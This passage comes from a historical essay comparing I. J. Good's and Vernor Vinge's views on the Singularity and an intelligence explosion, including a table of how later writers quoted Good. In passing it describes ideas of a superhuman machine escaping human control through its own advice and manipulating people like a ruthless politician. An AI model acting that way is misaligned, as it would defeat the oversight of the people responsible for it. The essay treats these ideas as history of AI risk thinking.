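Vinge revised his position too, though less dramatically. In February 2007 he gave a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, in San Francisco for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. His overall view had not changed since 2005, but for the talk he supposed that software never became good enough to bring about the Singularity, and asked what the following centuries might be like.

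One of Vinge's scenarios was a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, ending in a war that might destroy civilisation. Good's sentence about survival most naturally refers to this danger. Vinge looked to self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. He did not propose a superhuman machine as the solution.

In 2007 Vinge was very concerned about nuclear war, but the remedy he chose was space colonies, not Good's machine. This is further evidence that the end of the Cold War was not the only reason he left out Good's idea of a machine that rescues humanity in 1993. Colonies offer less than Good's machine might, since they would save the species but leave most people on Earth exposed. They also carry much less risk, because a failed colony would kill only its colonists, while a failed attempt to build a docile machine could kill everyone.

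The following year Vinge wrote *Signs of the Singularity* for *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineers' organisation whose meeting Good had addressed in 1963. He stood by his statement that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, barring catastrophes such as nuclear war. In 1993 he had written that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He now made an exception for catastrophes, but not for the possibility that people might decide against it.

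### How later writers quoted Good

The contrast between a hopeful Good and a fearful Vinge comes partly from how people have quoted them. Four parts of Good's argument affect how optimistic he seems, and different writers have quoted different parts.

| Where Good is quoted | Survival depends on the machine | Intelligence explosion | Docility condition | "Unimaginable" change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
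| Vinge, 1993 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIRI, *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* | No | Yes | No | No |
| Online collection of Good's sayings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Barrat, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| flyingpenguin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the five quotes the whole passage. The online collection of Good's sayings is the most misleading, because it keeps the sentence about survival but puts a full stop before the docility condition. Anyone who read Good only there would think he had promised salvation unconditionally. MIRI's page cuts the same condition but is less misleading, because it quotes Good mainly to explain how the explosion would work and discusses the dangers at length further down.

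Barrat restored the missing pieces. The title of his book, *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, takes its first half from Good and its second from Vinge. It leaves out Good's word "need", which had left people free to go on inventing, so the final invention sounds like the last thing people will do before the human era ends.

The title misstates what Good meant in 1965 but fits his views in 1998 very well. Barrat had always classed him with optimists such as Ray Kurzweil until he read the biographical note, which describes an invention that nobody can prevent and that may wipe out humanity.

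### Two authors or two papers?

The two papers differ on extinction, but Good had raised the possibility in print by 1959, when Vinge was a schoolboy, and he returned to it in 1970. Good had also already explained how a clever machine might escape control through its own advice when Vinge raised this as an objection to him. Vinge's criticism would have been accurate if he had complained that Good left these dangers out of his best-known paper.

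Why Good did so is harder to explain. He may have wanted to attract money, since he discusses the price of the machine and who might pay for it. But he had mentioned extermination in a lecture that IBM paid for, so having a sponsor did not always stop him from raising the dangers. They may just have seemed less relevant in a paper mostly about neurons.

Good and Vinge differed over competition for most of their careers. Good had once hoped that computers would help to weaken rivalry between countries, and in 1970 he still mentioned the proposal for "press-button peace". By 1998 he had come to share Vinge's premise, and thought this rivalry would prevent countries from stopping the machines.

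They also differed in what they expected to get from the machine. Good repeatedly wanted its advice, on politics in 1962, on its own control in 1965, and on ethics in 1982. Vinge distrusted such advice, and the projects he recommended were meant to make people part of the superhuman mind rather than outsiders relying on its advice. Good had also looked forward to close work between people and computers, but he never treated it as another way of producing an ultraintelligence.

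Good and Vinge differed most over what a superhuman mind would be like. In 1970 Good imagined a machine that would hire older men, pay them well and make fun of its critics. It would behave like a skilful and ruthless politician, and he advised people to watch it as they would watch one. Vinge thought that ideas such as the self would not fit minds that could merge, divide and change size, and that nobody could predict their behaviour by imagining a cleverer person. By the time of his 1998 note, Good had come to expect a much worse ending, but he still thought he could say what it would be.
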